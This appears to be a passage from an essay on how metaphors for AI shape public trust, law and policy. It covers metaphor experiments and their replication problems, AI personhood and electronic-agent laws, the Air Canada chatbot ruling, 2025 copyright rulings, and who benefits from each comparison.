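| The same, plus scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence | 21% |

Results for willingness to adopt AI were similar, with a rise from 10% to 18%. Warmth and competence predicted trust about as strongly as how often someone used AI did, and human-likeness predicted it more weakly. People who chose "thief" trusted AI less, while those who chose "brain" or "god" trusted it more.

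As Cheng and colleagues accept, their data cannot show that metaphors cause trust. Someone may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it, and all participants answered the metaphor question first, which could have influenced their later answers. Groups that used more human-like metaphors also did not always trust AI more. Women and non-binary people used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, whereas people of colour used more human-like metaphors than white people and trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues still advise designers to choose metaphors carefully, though this will affect trust only if metaphors influence it.

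### Crime as a beast or a virus

Cheng and colleagues treat it as established that metaphors can change people's behaviour, and one of their examples is a study about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it, with the same statistics in both versions. Those who read the beast version more often proposed catching and jailing criminals, while those who read the virus version more often proposed dealing with causes such as poverty.

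Further experiments found that a single word, "beast" or "virus", at the start of the report was enough to produce the difference. The same word had no effect at the end. Thinking of a synonym for the word before reading a report that did not contain it also had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret whatever they read next. Readers nearly always said that the statistics had influenced them. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a later paper in the series, reports the effect even in people who could not remember the metaphor.

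In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments and did not find the effect. They added a version that called crime a "problem". They also tested the original crime report with and without other phrases that might strengthen either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whichever word they saw.

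Their first three experiments were large enough to detect a medium effect but had only a 27% or 28% chance of detecting a small one. If a small effect existed, the chance that all three would miss it was

0.73 × 0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.38.

Steen and colleagues therefore made the fourth experiment larger. If its chance of detecting a small effect was 80%, as they assumed in planning, the chance that all four experiments would miss such an effect was about 0.38 × 0.2, or 8%.

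Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that general opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, and that the metaphors still made a difference in new experiments. Together, the studies suggest that a single word sometimes has a small effect. They give much less support to the original claim that one word can matter more than whether someone is a Democrat or a Republican. The effect might be larger for AI, because many people have less settled opinions about it than about crime, but the studies did not test that.

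### Experiments with descriptions of AI

A few experiments have changed the description of an AI system while keeping the system or the events the same. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues described the same travel assistant to people with metaphors that suggested different levels of skill. People were keener to try an assistant that sounded skilled, but those who had expected less liked it better after using it. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told some of their 310 participants that a chatbot had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and others that it had no motives. People who expected it to care found it more trustworthy.

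Kevin Petersen and Amit Almor tested whether describing an AI as an agent or a tool changes how much people blame it. Participants read a story in which an AI doctor gave dangerous advice, and the AI was described either as acting by itself or as an instrument. People with little experience of AI blamed it more when it was described as acting by itself, while experienced people did not. The statistical evidence was fairly weak, and the experiment measured opinions about one invented case.

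These studies show that descriptions can affect first impressions and how some people assign blame, but not that comparing AI with a species or a tool changes how people vote or what governments do. Other evidence on trust is even weaker about causes. Clara Colombatto and colleagues found that people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent were more likely to take its advice, while those who thought it had feelings were slightly less likely to. As Freire and colleagues note, the study does not show that these beliefs changed anyone's behaviour.

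In *Science* in 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that AI's technical vocabulary, including "agents", "goals" and "learning", consists largely of comparisons with people. She argued that these comparisons affect how far people trust language models, how scientists study them and how courts apply the law to them. For example, researchers who think of a model as an individual mind may give it a human IQ test, although a high score may not mean the same thing for a machine.

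Matthijs Maas, who studies technology law, collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review. He used examples from the history of internet regulation to argue that such analogies can influence policy at every stage, from what inventors build and researchers study to how judges apply existing law. Both Mitchell and Maas give good reasons to expect an effect, but neither measured its size.

Freire and colleagues list 21 risks of treating AI as human-like, including misplaced trust and emotional dependence. They describe the list as conceptual and do not estimate how common or serious each risk is. They recommend saying that a model's output contains an answer, not that the model knows it. This is sensible when the question is what a model understands. But treating a system as if it had goals, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, sometimes lets people better predict an agent's next action,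 so removing all human-like language would make some dangers harder to describe.

### Laws about personhood and agents

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, though nobody thinks a company has feelings, so a legislature can decide whether to make AI a legal person without first deciding whether it has a mind. Idaho excluded AI from legal personhood in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. In September 2025 an Ohio legislator, Thaddeus Claggett, introduced House Bill 469, which would go much further.

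Other laws deal with what automated systems do. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that a person uses to take actions without reviewing each one. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system but has no separate definition of an agent.

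| Law or bill | Main provision | Does it depend on a view of what AI is? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects | No |
| Utah, 2024 | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants, weather and other things | No |
| Ohio House Bill 469, introduced 2025 | Would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from personhood, marriage, owning property and running companies | Yes, that AI has no consciousness |
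| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, 1999 | Allows electronic agents to form contracts even if no person reviews them | Partly; the drafters' comment treats the agent as a tool |
| California Assembly Bill 316, 2025 | Bars developers and users from arguing in their defence that AI caused harm autonomously | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" | Only that such systems infer their outputs from inputs |

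The Idaho and Utah laws seem to be at least as much about disputes over nature as about AI. Campaigners in Utah had proposed legal rights for the Great Salt Lake, and the statute would block those too. It would still apply if scientists proved that an AI system was conscious. The Ohio bill, by contrast, would write into law an answer to the scientific question of whether AI systems can feel. Most of its practical rules don't depend on that answer, since a legislature can make owners pay for the harm their systems cause either way.

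The 1999 act's drafters called a program its user's tool because it has no will of its own. But they expected that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. A coding agent that buys computing time could already fit that definition, though it is harder to say how the law would treat a purchase its user never wanted.

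In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI did not need legal personality. One practical worry was that a company could shift its liability onto a robot with little money.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal, applying existing law, rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the tribunal did not need a theory of agency.

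Comparisons with human learning have played a larger part in copyright cases. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether companies could train language models on books without the authors' permission. In the Anthropic case, William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Two days later, in the Meta case, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a child cannot produce countless competing books with little time or effort.

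By the mechanism test, Chhabria had the better argument. Children and networks both learn from text, but the authors feared losing sales, and that harm depends on how much new writing the learner can produce. The judges disagreed about the comparison, but both companies won on the question of training. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had given too little evidence of lost sales. Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training but did not excuse its library of pirated books.

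### Who benefits from each comparison

Companies can gain from several comparisons at once. An "employee" sounds more valuable to investors than a program, and a "friend" may attract customers. If a model learns like a student, its developer has a better argument for using books without permission. If it is a tool, some of the blame for misuse may shift to the user. Some of these descriptions are compatible, but a company that calls its agent an employee should also accept an employer's liability for it.

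Critics of AI companies have interests too. The linguist Emily Bender helped popularise the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" does not name a coherent set of technologies, and traces how people have used the idea to allocate resources. Her metaphor could also shift resources from research on whether models understand to research on their social harms. Authors who call AI a thief may be owed money if courts agree with them. Farrell and his colleagues, who include a political scientist and a sociologist, describe AI as a social technology, which makes their disciplines more important.

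Safety advocates benefit when people see AI as a dangerous new agent. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety depend on donors who take that danger seriously, and frightening comparisons with evolution or gorillas make their work seem more urgent. Donors can also reward disagreement, as Open Philanthropy did when it gave first prize to Pope's essay against the comparison with evolution. Politicians also benefit when people see AI as an agent, because a ban on marrying AI gets more publicity than a rule about liability insurance.

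If someone benefits from a comparison, that is a reason to check it, but it does not make the comparison false. The Office of Naval Research wanted good publicity for Rosenblatt's machine in 1958, and much of what it got was nonsense, but the machine was still an ancestor of today's neural networks.
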